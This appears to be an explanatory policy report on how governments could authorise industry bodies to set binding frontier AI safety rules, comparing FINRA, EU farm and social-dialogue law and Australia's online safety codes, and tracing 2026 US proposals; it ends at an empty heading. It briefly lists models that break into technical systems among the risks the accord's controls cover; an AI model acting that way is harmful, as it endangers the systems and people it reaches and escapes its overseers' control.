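# Criteria for authorising industry bodies to set binding AI safety standards

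## How a private body's rules become binding, and where AI stands

In many industries, firms must follow rules written by a private body. Stockbrokers in the United States, social media companies in Australia and fruit growers in the European Union all work under some rules of this kind, and a firm that breaks them can face a fine or lose its business. An association of firms drafts the rules and its members or board approve them, but at that point they bind only the association's members. Authorisation is the government decision that lets a private body make rules with legal force.

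AI safety standards are requirements on how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, guards them against theft and misuse, and monitors how they behave in use. They would apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A law has to identify these companies by some threshold of computing power, money or capability. In 2026, Google, the Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis and US officials all proposed an industry body with binding powers for AI. Governments may therefore soon have to decide what such a body must show before anyone has to obey it.

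### Four routes to legal force

The most direct way to make a private body's rules binding is to require firms to join it. US law requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit funded by its member firms. FINRA writes conduct rules, inspects its members, fines them and can expel them, which for most firms means they can no longer deal in securities with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA, approves most FINRA rules before they take effect, can change them afterwards, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. FINRA is the standard example of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency.

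A government can also leave membership of an industry body voluntary and make the body's code binding by approving it. Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, associations that represent a section of the online industry can draft a code on harmful material, publish it for comment and submit it to the eSafety Commissioner, a public regulator. If the commissioner finds the safeguards adequate and registers the code, it covers every company in that section, including those that never joined the association. The commissioner can order a company to comply and seek penalties in court if it refuses. If the draft is too weak, the commissioner can write a standard instead.

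Extension makes a body's rules for its own members binding on other firms too. Under EU farm law, a growers' or traders' organisation that has adopted a rule for its members, on marketing for instance, can ask the national government to apply it for a limited time to everyone else in the same trade and region. The government may agree only if the organisation is large enough. In most sectors it must account for at least two thirds of the volume of the product, and an organisation of producers must also include more than half of the producers.

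The least coercive route is a presumption of conformity. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC, two private standards associations, to write a technical standard that spells out what a legal requirement means in practice. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirement. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show by other means that it complies. Most would rather avoid that expense and uncertainty, so the standard can end up governing nearly every company.

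These routes differ in what the government judges and when. In Australia, the regulator reads the code and can reject it on its merits. Where membership is compulsory, the government assesses the body at the start and then reviews its rules as the body makes them. Extension depends most on the size of the membership, and a flawed membership test does the most damage there, because a large membership is much of the reason for imposing the rule on outsiders.

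### Why a voluntary group stops at its own members

A consortium without any of these routes relies on its members' consent. It can publish a demanding rule and expel a member that ignores it, but the expelled company can keep training models, and the consortium cannot penalise companies that never joined.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) is a mostly favourable review of the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It raises the question of what would happen to a new frontier lab that appeared next year and declined to sign. Courts might come to treat the accord's practices as industry custom and hold the newcomer to them, but that would require litigation, which takes time. Smaller companies also complain that the large ones are shaping rules that may eventually govern them, without giving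 them a say.

There is one legal route to enforcing a company's public pledge. The Cato Institute noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, might pursue a company that publicly promises something and fails to do it. Companies that make no pledge avoid this risk, which gives them a reason not to sign one.

### What an authorisation test can ask

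A government thinking of giving a body one of these routes can first ask whom the body represents. A representativeness test is a legal requirement that the body speak for enough of those its rules would bind or affect. The result depends on the reference group, meaning the firms or people against which the government measures the membership, and on what the test counts. A headcount test counts the share of firms that are members, while a market-share test counts members' share of output, revenue or some other volume. Suppose a field has twenty companies and four of them take 90% of the revenue. An association of those four would pass a two-thirds market-share test but fail a headcount test with a threshold above 20%. If the reference group were widened to include customers, workers and people whom an accident could hurt, the same association would represent only a very small share of it.

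Competence is separate from representativeness, since even a perfectly representative association can write bad rules if nobody in it understands the technology. AI companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. A commentary in the National Law Review gave this as a reason to have developers prove that their controls work, because a regulator's list of required safeguards could soon be out of date.

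The need for independence can conflict with the need for expertise. The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and a rule-maker staffed by them is open to capture, meaning it may come to serve the interests of those it regulates. One common remedy is to reserve board seats for independent governors, who have no material business tie to a regulated firm. This sacrifices some expertise, and how much depends on how many capable people work outside the companies.

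A standards body can have open or closed procedures regardless of who sits on its board. An open body publishes its drafts and responds to outside comments. It may also accept a balance requirement, which bars any single interest group from dominating the committee that writes a standard.

An industry body authorised to set binding rules needs someone above it who can overrule it, because a firm that must obey a rule it had no part in writing will want somewhere to appeal. The SEC has this role over FINRA. A trade association that only publishes non-binding guidance has no such overseer and doesn't need one.

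These questions concern legitimacy, a word people use in at least three senses. Political scientists speak of input legitimacy when those who must live with a rule had a say in it, throughput legitimacy when the rule-maker followed a fair process, and output legitimacy when the rule works. Representation mostly serves the first, openness and independence the second, and competence the third, while a power to overrule can repair failures of any kind if the overseer uses it well. A rule can easily be legitimate in one sense but not another. A dozen engineers from rival labs might settle a good rule on biological risk in a week with nobody else in the room, while a committee representing every interest might take four years to write a worse one. Much of the disagreement about who should write AI safety rules is over which of these outcomes people mind more.

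### The White House accord and its December deadlines

The nearest thing to a common industry rulebook for frontier AI in the United States is a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. The text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quoted at length, commits each company to four layers of checks:

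1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and after release. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes what they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

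The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text leaves open whether lawmakers will later write the four steps into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be policing each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but it is not legally binding. It has no penalties, supervising agency or certification process, the National Law Review pointed out, and it does not settle who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether the results will be public. A company can choose and pay its own auditor. Many industries allow this, but they usually have rules on auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest, and the accord has none yet.

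The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force (SpaceX now appears on the list in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The companies will also "aim", in White House wording quoted by CNA, to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

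The January commitment is for each company to have internal standards, so six companies could meet it with six different documents. A shared standard would need a body to write it, which could be the Frontier Model Forum. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian account of the White House statement, reports that the signatories agreed to coordinate their work through the Forum and stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls. CNA's shorter account of the same statement doesn't mention the Forum, so the evidence for the Forum's role is weaker than the evidence for the dates.

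### What the Frontier Model Forum is

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry association through which leading AI developers work on frontier safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. Its *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It concentrates on severe dangers such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and it does not lobby. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board.

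So far the Frontier Model Forum has produced advice. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists briefs and technical reports on testing, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and third-party assessment, as well as a March 2025 agreement under which members share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This work is useful groundwork for a standard-setter and some evidence of competence. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year. None of its three tasks includes writing binding rules, inspecting members or punishing them. All six board members in the report held posts at member companies, mostly in policy or governance, so none was independent.

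To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must also publicly acknowledge the risks of such models, have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, and commit to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

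These conditions are sensible for a club that wants serious members, but less suited to a body that sets binding rules for a whole field. Companies with poor safety records are the ones that most need to be bound, and the Forum's criteria would keep them out.

### Whether any test decided who does this work

Nothing in the public record suggests that formal criteria determined which companies signed the AI industry pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and talked about AI regulation. He then approached Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped bring companies in, according to NDTV's retelling, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). A larger group came to the White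 House, and six companies signed. None of these accounts mentions a capability threshold, a count of the companies in the field or a call for other candidates.

The Forum also seems to have been chosen informally. It already existed and had done related work, which may be reason enough for a voluntary arrangement. But in December 2025 its board had members from only four of the six signatories. No government has examined whom it represents, how it makes decisions or how independent it is, and no law required anyone to.

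AI also lacks a supervising agency. The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, answers to the White House under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. Its other leading members include the chairman of the FTC, the one agency with an obvious basis for acting on broken promises. But El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that, as of early October, nothing the administration had released gave the group a part in enforcing the accord. Trump had also ruled out federal AI regulation by then. By December the task force had gone further and was agreeing dates with the companies, but that is still well short of a power to approve or veto a rule. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reported that the group had 120 days from its creation to recommend what the federal role should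 be, so its recommendation is due at about the same time as the companies' January deadline.

If Congress or an agency then decides to turn the companies' standards into law, it will have to decide which industry body, if any, may set binding rules. There are four main views. One is that a body may bind the whole field once it represents enough of the firms in it. Another would require every frontier developer to join a single body overseen by a government agency. A third would authorise only bodies in which developers share control with others the rules affect, such as users, workers and independent researchers. The fourth would leave binding rules entirely to public authorities.

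## The case for authorising a body that represents the firms it would bind

The argument for letting an association bind a whole industry starts with its members' knowledge. A company that has spent months testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons knows which tests a model can pass by repeating answers it saw in training, and roughly what another month of testing would cost. Companies that write the rules can use this information from the start, while a regulator can demand it only once it knows what to ask for.

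Defenders of industry rule-making add that firms comply more readily with rules they helped to write. This is plausible, since people who drafted a rule understand it and have already persuaded their employers to accept it, but it is hard to show. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, made a narrower case when she registered six industry codes in September 2025. In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, she said the public could be confident that the codes contained measures the industry itself considered proportionate and feasible. Her argument concerns firms' ability to comply and does not rely on their willingness, and her office enforces the codes.

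The stronger argument is that firms outside a safety rule can undercut the firms that follow it. If five AI companies hold each new model back for two months of testing and a sixth doesn't, the sixth reaches customers first, and each of the five has a reason to shorten its tests. Binding the sixth company removes its head start and keeps the rule from failing in this way.

This view requires the association to be representative because otherwise two firms could make the same argument about the other fifty in their industry. If most firms have already accepted a rule, the government has some evidence that an ordinary firm can afford to comply, and imposing the rule overrides fewer objectors. Eurofound (2017), the EU's research agency for working conditions, treats representativeness as what entitles unions and employers' associations to act for their members. Binding non-members is a bigger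 step, and laws in the United States, the European Union and Australia set quite different conditions for it.

### US securities law asks whether the association can do the job

FINRA holds its powers under *Registered securities associations*, a section of the U.S. Code that sets fifteen conditions for registering an association of brokers and dealers. The condition on size requires the SEC to decide whether the association will be able to carry out the purposes of the law, given the number of its members, where they are and the scope of their transactions. It does not specify a percentage.

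Under this test, the SEC judges whether an association will be able to oversee its market. An association with fewer than half of the country's brokers might pass if those brokers did most of the trading and worked in every region. One with nearly all the brokers in New York and hardly any elsewhere might fail, because it could not monitor the rest of the market. The SEC can adapt the test as the industry changes, but this flexibility makes its decisions hard to predict and hard for rejected applicants to challenge. An association too small to pass can instead register as an affiliate of a national association that agrees to admit it, provided it meets most of the other conditions.

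Those other conditions serve much of the purpose that a membership threshold serves elsewhere. The association must let any registered broker or dealer join, with some exceptions. It may reject a firm that is financially weak, lacks competent staff or is likely to repeat past misconduct, but it may not reject one because of how much business it does. It therefore can't bind a small broker while excluding it for its size.

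The Frontier Model Forum also screens applicants, but a company it rejects can still operate, whereas a broker rejected by FINRA generally cannot. Strict entry conditions make sense for a rule-making body only if firms need membership to operate.

The statute also requires the association's rules to give members "fair representation" in choosing directors and running its affairs. The phrase leaves open whether each firm should have one vote or large firms should have more. At least one director must represent investors and issuers (the companies whose securities the brokers sell) and must have no connection with a member or with any other broker or dealer. A single outsider could meet this requirement.

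Congress did not trust a broad membership to prevent abuse, so it set requirements for the association's rules and disciplinary process. The rules may not fix minimum profits or commission rates, discriminate unfairly between customers or brokers, or burden competition more than the law's purposes require. They must aim to protect investors and the public interest. The association must tell a firm facing punishment the specific charges, give it a chance to answer them and provide written reasons.

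The statute even allows some commercial pressure on firms that stay outside. An association's rules may require members to offer certain non-member professionals only the prices and terms that they offer the general public, which denies them trade discounts. Competitors who agreed to do this without statutory permission would risk an antitrust case. AI companies would need similar legal protection if they wanted to make membership more attractive by, for instance, reserving favourable terms for computing power for members.

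### EU farm law counts tonnes and growers

Article 164 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1308/2013* (2013), which governs agricultural markets, leaves officials much less to judge. In most sectors, an organisation seeking extension must account for at least two thirds of the volume, and a producers' organisation must also include more than half of the producers. An organisation that meets these thresholds is eligible, but the government can still refuse.

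The law combines a market-share test with a headcount test so that neither a few large growers nor many small ones can bind the others without some support from them. Suppose a region has 100 growers and the ten largest grow 70% of the crop. Those ten meet the market-share test by themselves, but they need 41 smaller growers to join before they can bind anyone. The 90 small growers could easily pass the headcount test, but they grow only 30% of the crop, so they can't impose a rule on the farms that grow most of it. An organisation that brings growers together with processors or traders doesn't have to pass the headcount test, so it can more easily qualify with the support of only a handful of large companies.

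*Producer Organisations* (2018), part of the detailed EU rules for fruit and vegetables, also sets time limits. A rule must have been in force for at least a year before a government can extend it, and the extension can last no more than three years. Governments may waive the one-year requirement for rules with certain aims.

The one-year condition is one of the better ideas in any of these laws, because it makes members live with a rule before they impose it on others. Members learn what the rule costs, and officials can see how it worked. The three-year limit prevents an organisation that has lost members from continuing to bind outsiders based on an old membership count. An AI association could adopt both conditions, though a year is a long trial when companies may replace a model several times in that period. A few months might be enough for a testing rule that applies to every release.

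Farm law counts only businesses in the trade, so both calculations leave out pickers, shoppers and people who live beside the orchards. This omission matters less for a rule on the size of apples in a crate, most of whose costs fall on growers, than for a rule on spraying.

### The parental leave case and what it means to be representative

An unusual procedure in EU employment law lets private organisations write legislation. Before the European Commission proposes a law on working conditions, it must consult the "social partners", the organisations that represent employers and workers across the EU. They can choose to negotiate the matter themselves, and then have nine months to do so. If they reach an agreement, they can ask for it to become EU law. The Commission decides whether to propose it, and the Council, where national ministers sit, decides whether to adopt it. The European Parliament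 does not vote on it.

The first law of this kind began as an agreement on minimum rights to parental leave, reached in December 1995 by UNICE, representing private employers, CEEP, representing public enterprises, and the trade union confederation ETUC. The Council turned the agreement into a directive in June 1996. UEAPME, an association of craft businesses and small and medium-sized firms, had asked to take part but was not given a seat. It sued to have the directive annulled or, failing that, declared inapplicable to small firms, arguing that UNICE did not adequately represent them (Eurofound, *ECJ rejects UEAPME's case against the parental leave Directive*, 1998).

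The Court of First Instance, then the lower of the EU's two main courts, held in *UEAPME v Council* in June 1998 that UEAPME had no right to a place in the talks. Negotiation was a matter for the organisations willing to negotiate with each other, and the Commission could not force them to admit anyone.

The court said the position changed once the negotiators asked for their agreement to have legal force. An ordinary directive draws its democratic legitimacy from Parliament's involvement. This procedure left Parliament out, so the EU's principle of democracy required that the people take part instead through the organisations that signed the agreement. The Commission and the Council therefore had to verify that the signatories were representative, and refuse to make the agreement law if they weren't.

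The court asked whether the signatories, taken together, were sufficiently representative in relation to the content of the agreement. The English version of the judgment calls this "sufficient collective representativity". Thompsons' *EU social dialogue the court weighs in*, an analysis by a British trade union law firm, points out that the French original speaks of cumulative representativity, which makes it clearer that organisations can meet the standard together even if each is far from representative alone. The court also held that an excluded organisation could go to court and block the law if the signatories needed its participation to reach the required level.

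UEAPME failed to show that it was such an organisation. It relied on its claim to represent 6.6 million small firms, far more than UNICE did. The court accepted that numbers could count but refused to treat them as decisive. Because the agreement covered every employment relationship, the signatories had to be able to speak for every category of employer and worker. UNICE had a general mandate covering private firms of all sizes, and between a third and two thirds of UEAPME's firms, depending on whose figures one used, also belonged to a UNICE affiliate. The Council also said that most of UEAPME's members had no employees, which weakened its claim to speak for employers, and UEAPME produced no solid evidence against this.

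The judges contrasted UEAPME with CEEP. If CEEP had been missing, public employers would have had no representative and the signatories would have failed the test, whatever their combined size. The court dismissed UEAPME's case as inadmissible, and UEAPME later withdrew its appeal to the higher court.

The judgment offers a third way to measure representativeness, alongside headcount and market share, which is to check whether every category of party that a rule binds has a representative involved in setting it. For AI, this would mean asking who represents companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download, or young companies about to cross the legal threshold. An association of the largest laboratories might cover most of the industry's revenue and still leave out such a category.

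The test is also vague, since the judges never said how much representation is enough or who decides what counts as a category. UEAPME thought small firms were a separate category. The court thought a general employers' association could represent them, and gave some weight to a clause in the agreement that allowed special arrangements for small businesses. A government that wanted a particular association to pass could usually define the categories to suit that association.

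Two decades later, the EU's highest court decided what an association gains by passing the representativeness test. In December 2015, representatives of government workers and their employers agreed on rules for informing and consulting staff in central government. They asked for the agreement to become EU law, but the Commission refused in March 2018. It gave three reasons, none of which concerned whom the signatories represented: the organisation of central government was a matter for each country, many countries already had such rules, and protection would vary with how centralised a state was.

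EPSU, a federation of public service unions, argued that the Commission could refuse only if the signatories were unrepresentative or the agreement was unlawful. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2021), holding that the Commission must decide for itself whether a law is appropriate in the general interest of the EU. EPSU's reading would have put the interests of the signatories alone above that task, and given private organisations a power over the Commission that neither Parliament nor the Council has. The 1998 judgment did not help EPSU, because it required the Commission to check representativeness "in particular", which left room for other checks.

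The unions saw this as a serious loss. The transport workers' federation, in *European Commission must protect social dialogue not undermine it*, said the ruling denied about 10 million government workers rights that their representatives had already negotiated. Carré and Steiert, in *Social Europe without Social Dialogue*, expect such negotiation to play a limited role in future EU social policy. Under the two judgments, a group must be representative to have its agreement made law, and it must also persuade a public authority that the agreement deserves it. For an authorisation test, that rules out the purest form of the view, in which an association that passes a membership test is entitled to bind everyone else.

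### Australia sends the codes back

Australia puts very little weight on how many members an association has. The association must represent the section of the online industry that a code covers, but the law sets no percentage. In July 2024 the eSafety Commissioner sent notices to five associations for the second set of codes, which covers material unsuitable for children. The five, named in eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*, represent mobile networks, telecoms companies, electronics suppliers, digital platforms and the games industry.

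The commissioner later decides whether the draft provides "appropriate community safeguards". She may write her own standard only if it doesn't, so the industry always gets the first attempt, but it knows that it may lose control of the text if the draft is poor.

The first set of codes dealt with the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. Associations submitted eight drafts, and the commissioner announced her decisions on 1 June 2023. Communications Alliance (2023), a telecoms association, listed the five she accepted as those for social media, app stores, hosting, internet providers and equipment. She refused two, one covering messaging, online games and dating services, and the other covering apps, websites and file storage such as Apple's iCloud. She objected that email and some messaging services would have had no duty to detect illegal material, according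 to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner rejects registration of two online safety codes*.

The commissioner then wrote standards for both sections. Her drafts, which Medianet (2023) described that November, included a duty to detect and deter unlawful content proactively, which the industry's version had avoided. Both standards are now in force.

The eSafety Commissioner held back her decision on the remaining draft, for search engines, because it did not adequately account for how quickly companies were building generative AI into search, according to eSafety's *Significant online safety milestone reached as Australia's world-leading industry codes commence*. The associations redrafted it, and she registered the new version in September 2023. Some of the companies that these associations represent were among those adding AI to search, so the industry had the relevant knowledge, but that did not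 guarantee that the draft would reflect it.

The associations submitted their drafts of the second set in February and March 2025, and in April the commissioner told them that, in her preliminary view, the codes did not provide adequate safeguards. eSafety later explained that the drafts left it largely to parents to switch on protections that should have been on by default, lacked age checks in important places, and did too little about AI chatbots that simulate sexual interactions with children.

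Revised drafts arrived in May. The commissioner registered three codes on 27 June, for search engines, hosting and internet providers, and asked for changes to the rest. One of her main concerns was that the provisions on AI companion chatbots, which users talk to as friends or partners, did not cover chatbots built into messaging or social media services. She registered the other six codes on 9 September 2025, and *Australia's digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025) praised the outcome.

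Those six codes took effect on 9 March 2026, the date given in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025). Generative AI services, including companion chatbots, must now take meaningful steps to keep sexual, violent and self-harm material from children. A company that ignores a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Industry associations have thus already drafted binding rules for AI products in Australia, although these rules concern what children see and have little to do with weapons or loss of control.

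Judging by their names, none of the five associations was set up for AI companies. The codes covered chatbots because they fell within a broad legal category of online service. A start-up that sells only a companion chatbot may have had no say in the drafting beyond the month-long public consultation, so an Australian equivalent of UEAPME might have had a good complaint.

Standards written by the commissioner go before Parliament, which can disallow them, but eSafety explains that industry codes do not. Oddly, rules drafted by private associations therefore get less scrutiny from elected politicians than rules drafted by a public official. The European court reasoned that without parliamentary involvement, the private authors need stronger credentials. Australian law instead requires little proof that the associations are representative and relies on the commissioner to judge the text.

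### What the tests count

| Law | What officials check | Numerical threshold | Whom the membership test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Number and location of members, scope of their transactions | None | Investors and issuers, who get at least one director |
| EU farm law | Share of volume; for producers' organisations, also share of producers | About two thirds of volume in most sectors; more than half of producers | Workers, consumers, neighbours |
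| EU social dialogue | Whether the signatories together cover every category of employer and worker affected | None | People outside the employment relationship, such as customers |
| Australian online codes | Whether the association represents a section of the industry | None | Users, children and parents, whom drafters must consult |

Australia's entry test is the loosest of the four, and a country that copied it without the commissioner's powers would have hardly any check left.

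One clear advantage of a numerical threshold is that a small firm can check whether an association meets it. An outsider who thinks an association has exaggerated its share can produce other figures and ask a court to compare them. Arguing that the SEC misjudged an association's capacity is much harder. But the share depends on the reference group, and an official who defines the region or product narrowly enough can help almost any organisation reach two thirds.

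Of these four systems, only EU social dialogue requires a second interest to agree before there is a rule. Employers cannot produce a parental leave agreement without the unions. In the other three, an association of firms can write the whole text, and other people comment on it or hope that an official will protect them.

### Whether firms can speak for the people at risk

The main objection to this view is that every one of these counts could reach 100% and still leave out the people who matter most. If every AI company in the world joined one association and agreed on how much testing is enough before a release, that would show only that the companies found the rule tolerable. Nobody would have asked the people exposed to a failed safeguard whether they accepted the remaining danger.

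A firm may reasonably ask why it must obey its competitors. A membership test is designed to answer that question, and the share of the industry that has accepted the rule is a reasonable part of the answer. A bystander is more likely to ask why the rule isn't stricter, and for them support from a large majority of firms may even be a bad sign, because companies agree most easily on rules that cost them little.

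Reale (2003), in *Representation of Interests, Participatory Democracy and Lawmaking in the European Union*, made a related criticism of EU social dialogue, where the case for representation should be strongest because workers have unions. The European organisations that signed the agreements had no formal mandate from their national members to negotiate. Those members were federations, several steps away from any individual worker or employer, and many workers belonged to no union. Reale concluded that only a very small fraction of the citizens bound by an agreement had been represented in making it. She considered real representativeness necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy, and wanted clearer tests and a larger role for public institutions, possibly including Parliament.

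The criticism applies more strongly to AI. A worker who disliked the parental leave agreement could at least join a union and try to change its position, but someone worried about an engineered pandemic has no comparable way to join and influence an association of AI developers.

Defenders of industry rule-making reply that the association does not have to protect the public by itself. It contributes knowledge and the firms' agreement, and the agency refuses any rule that gives the public too little protection. The Australian record supports this reply fairly well. The commissioner refused codes without a duty to detect abuse material, rejected the idea that parents should do most of the work, and extended the chatbot provisions to services that the drafters had left out. International Justice Mission Australia, an advocacy group, backed the 2023 refusals (Bushell-Embling, 2023, *eSafety's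 decision to reject online safety codes welcomed*).

The same record also supports the objection. The commissioner did not approve three of the eight drafts in the first set at the first decision, and none of the drafts in the second set was good enough as first submitted. Without the commissioner's review, the associations would have bound the industry to weaker rules that protected children less. The codes' approval also shows only that the commissioner was satisfied with the text. It will take longer to learn whether children now see less of this material.

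The back-and-forth was also slow. Twenty months passed between the notices of July 2024 and the chatbot rules taking effect, while companion apps were multiplying. The regulator might have been no faster drafting alone, since she would still have had to learn what the companies knew and consult them. But a frontier AI company can go through several generations of models in twenty months, and a rule about testing them might describe methods nobody uses any more.

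If the reply is right, the agency protects the public, and the membership test serves instead to protect firms that had no part in writing the rule from competitors that did. That protection is still worth having, and it could decide whether a small AI company survives. If so, a government also cannot make up for a weak agency by demanding a larger membership, because the additional members would be more firms. In the United States, the White House task force has no power to refuse a standard that AI companies write. An association authorised under those conditions could represent every frontier developer in the country, and still nobody could send its rules back on the public's behalf.

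## The case for a supervised body that every frontier developer must join

An association that seeks extension recruits members first and then asks a government whether it has enough of them. Under compulsory membership, a statute defines a frontier developer, and every company that fits the definition has to join. Because the body then includes every frontier developer by law, officials would learn nothing from a headcount or market-share test. The dispute about representation is instead about who votes in the body, who sits on its board and who can overrule them.

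Compulsory membership also deals with undercutting more directly, because it can bind a company that would never have volunteered. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gave two examples of companies cutting back their safety commitments under competitive pressure. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while rivals were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. A statute that binds every lab to the same rule removes that pressure. It can also exempt the labs' safety work from antitrust law, which otherwise makes it risky for competitors to agree on how long to delay a product.

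### How FINRA governs its members

The American proposals all borrow from FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. Stock exchanges also regulate themselves under the SEC, but a company can choose which exchange to list on and so which rules to follow. Brokerages have no such choice, so FINRA's rules govern at least one side of virtually every securities transaction in the country.

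Public governors outnumber industry governors 12 to 10 on FINRA's board, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Public governors are the board's independent members, while industry governors must have a current or recent association with a member firm.

FINRA can change its rules by two routes. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and for the next 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A major revision needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. In his April essay, Thomas proposed giving an AI body both routes, with the fast one for updates to test benchmarks and evaluation methods. The fast route would be much quicker than the twenty months Australia needed for its chatbot rules. But a new benchmark isn't always a minor change, because a company may be unable to sell a model that passed the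 old test but fails the new one.

### From an essay in April to a stalled order in August

Thomas made his first proposal while he was a student at Harvard Law School. He wanted Congress to create a new supervising agency that would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's regulator. He argued that every major frontier lab except xAI already belonged to the Forum, but that it lacked statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

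Google took up the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to Thomas's essay and calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The FARO would check labs' safety and security practices before they launched frontier models on the US market.

By then the government was giving companies reasons to want a more predictable regulator. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes at officials' request before releasing its latest model. Both companies called the interventions excessive.

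Hassabis's essay followed in July. He called for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight that would test frontier models before release and could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 14 July). Among his competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan "thoughtful", Elon Musk thought it a good starting point and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

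Within a week there was news of a similar plan inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) said the plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, so the plan would, unusually, let an industry that AI might harm help write the rules for AI. It remained unclear how the body would raise its money and what the SEC would do.

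The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering companies with state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess's (2026) *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly* reported that it had stalled by late August. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* attributed the failure of one plan for an industry-funded regulator to Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Musk, who had taken their concerns to Trump. Musk's praise in July evidently did not extend to this version. In September Trump said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president".

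The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reported. Their plan to launch it without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, emerged later that month. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the enforcement powers of the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

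SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for auditors and support outside organisations that test models before release, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. This would address some of what the White House accord left open, such as who counts as an independent auditor. But no statute would require developers to join SAFA and no agency would supervise it, so for now it would be another voluntary consortium.

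Any binding version probably depends on Congress, which could instead have a government agency develop the standards. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that would give this job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Democrats won both houses the following month. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for legislation on frontier model safety, but warns that divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

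### Where the designs agree and differ

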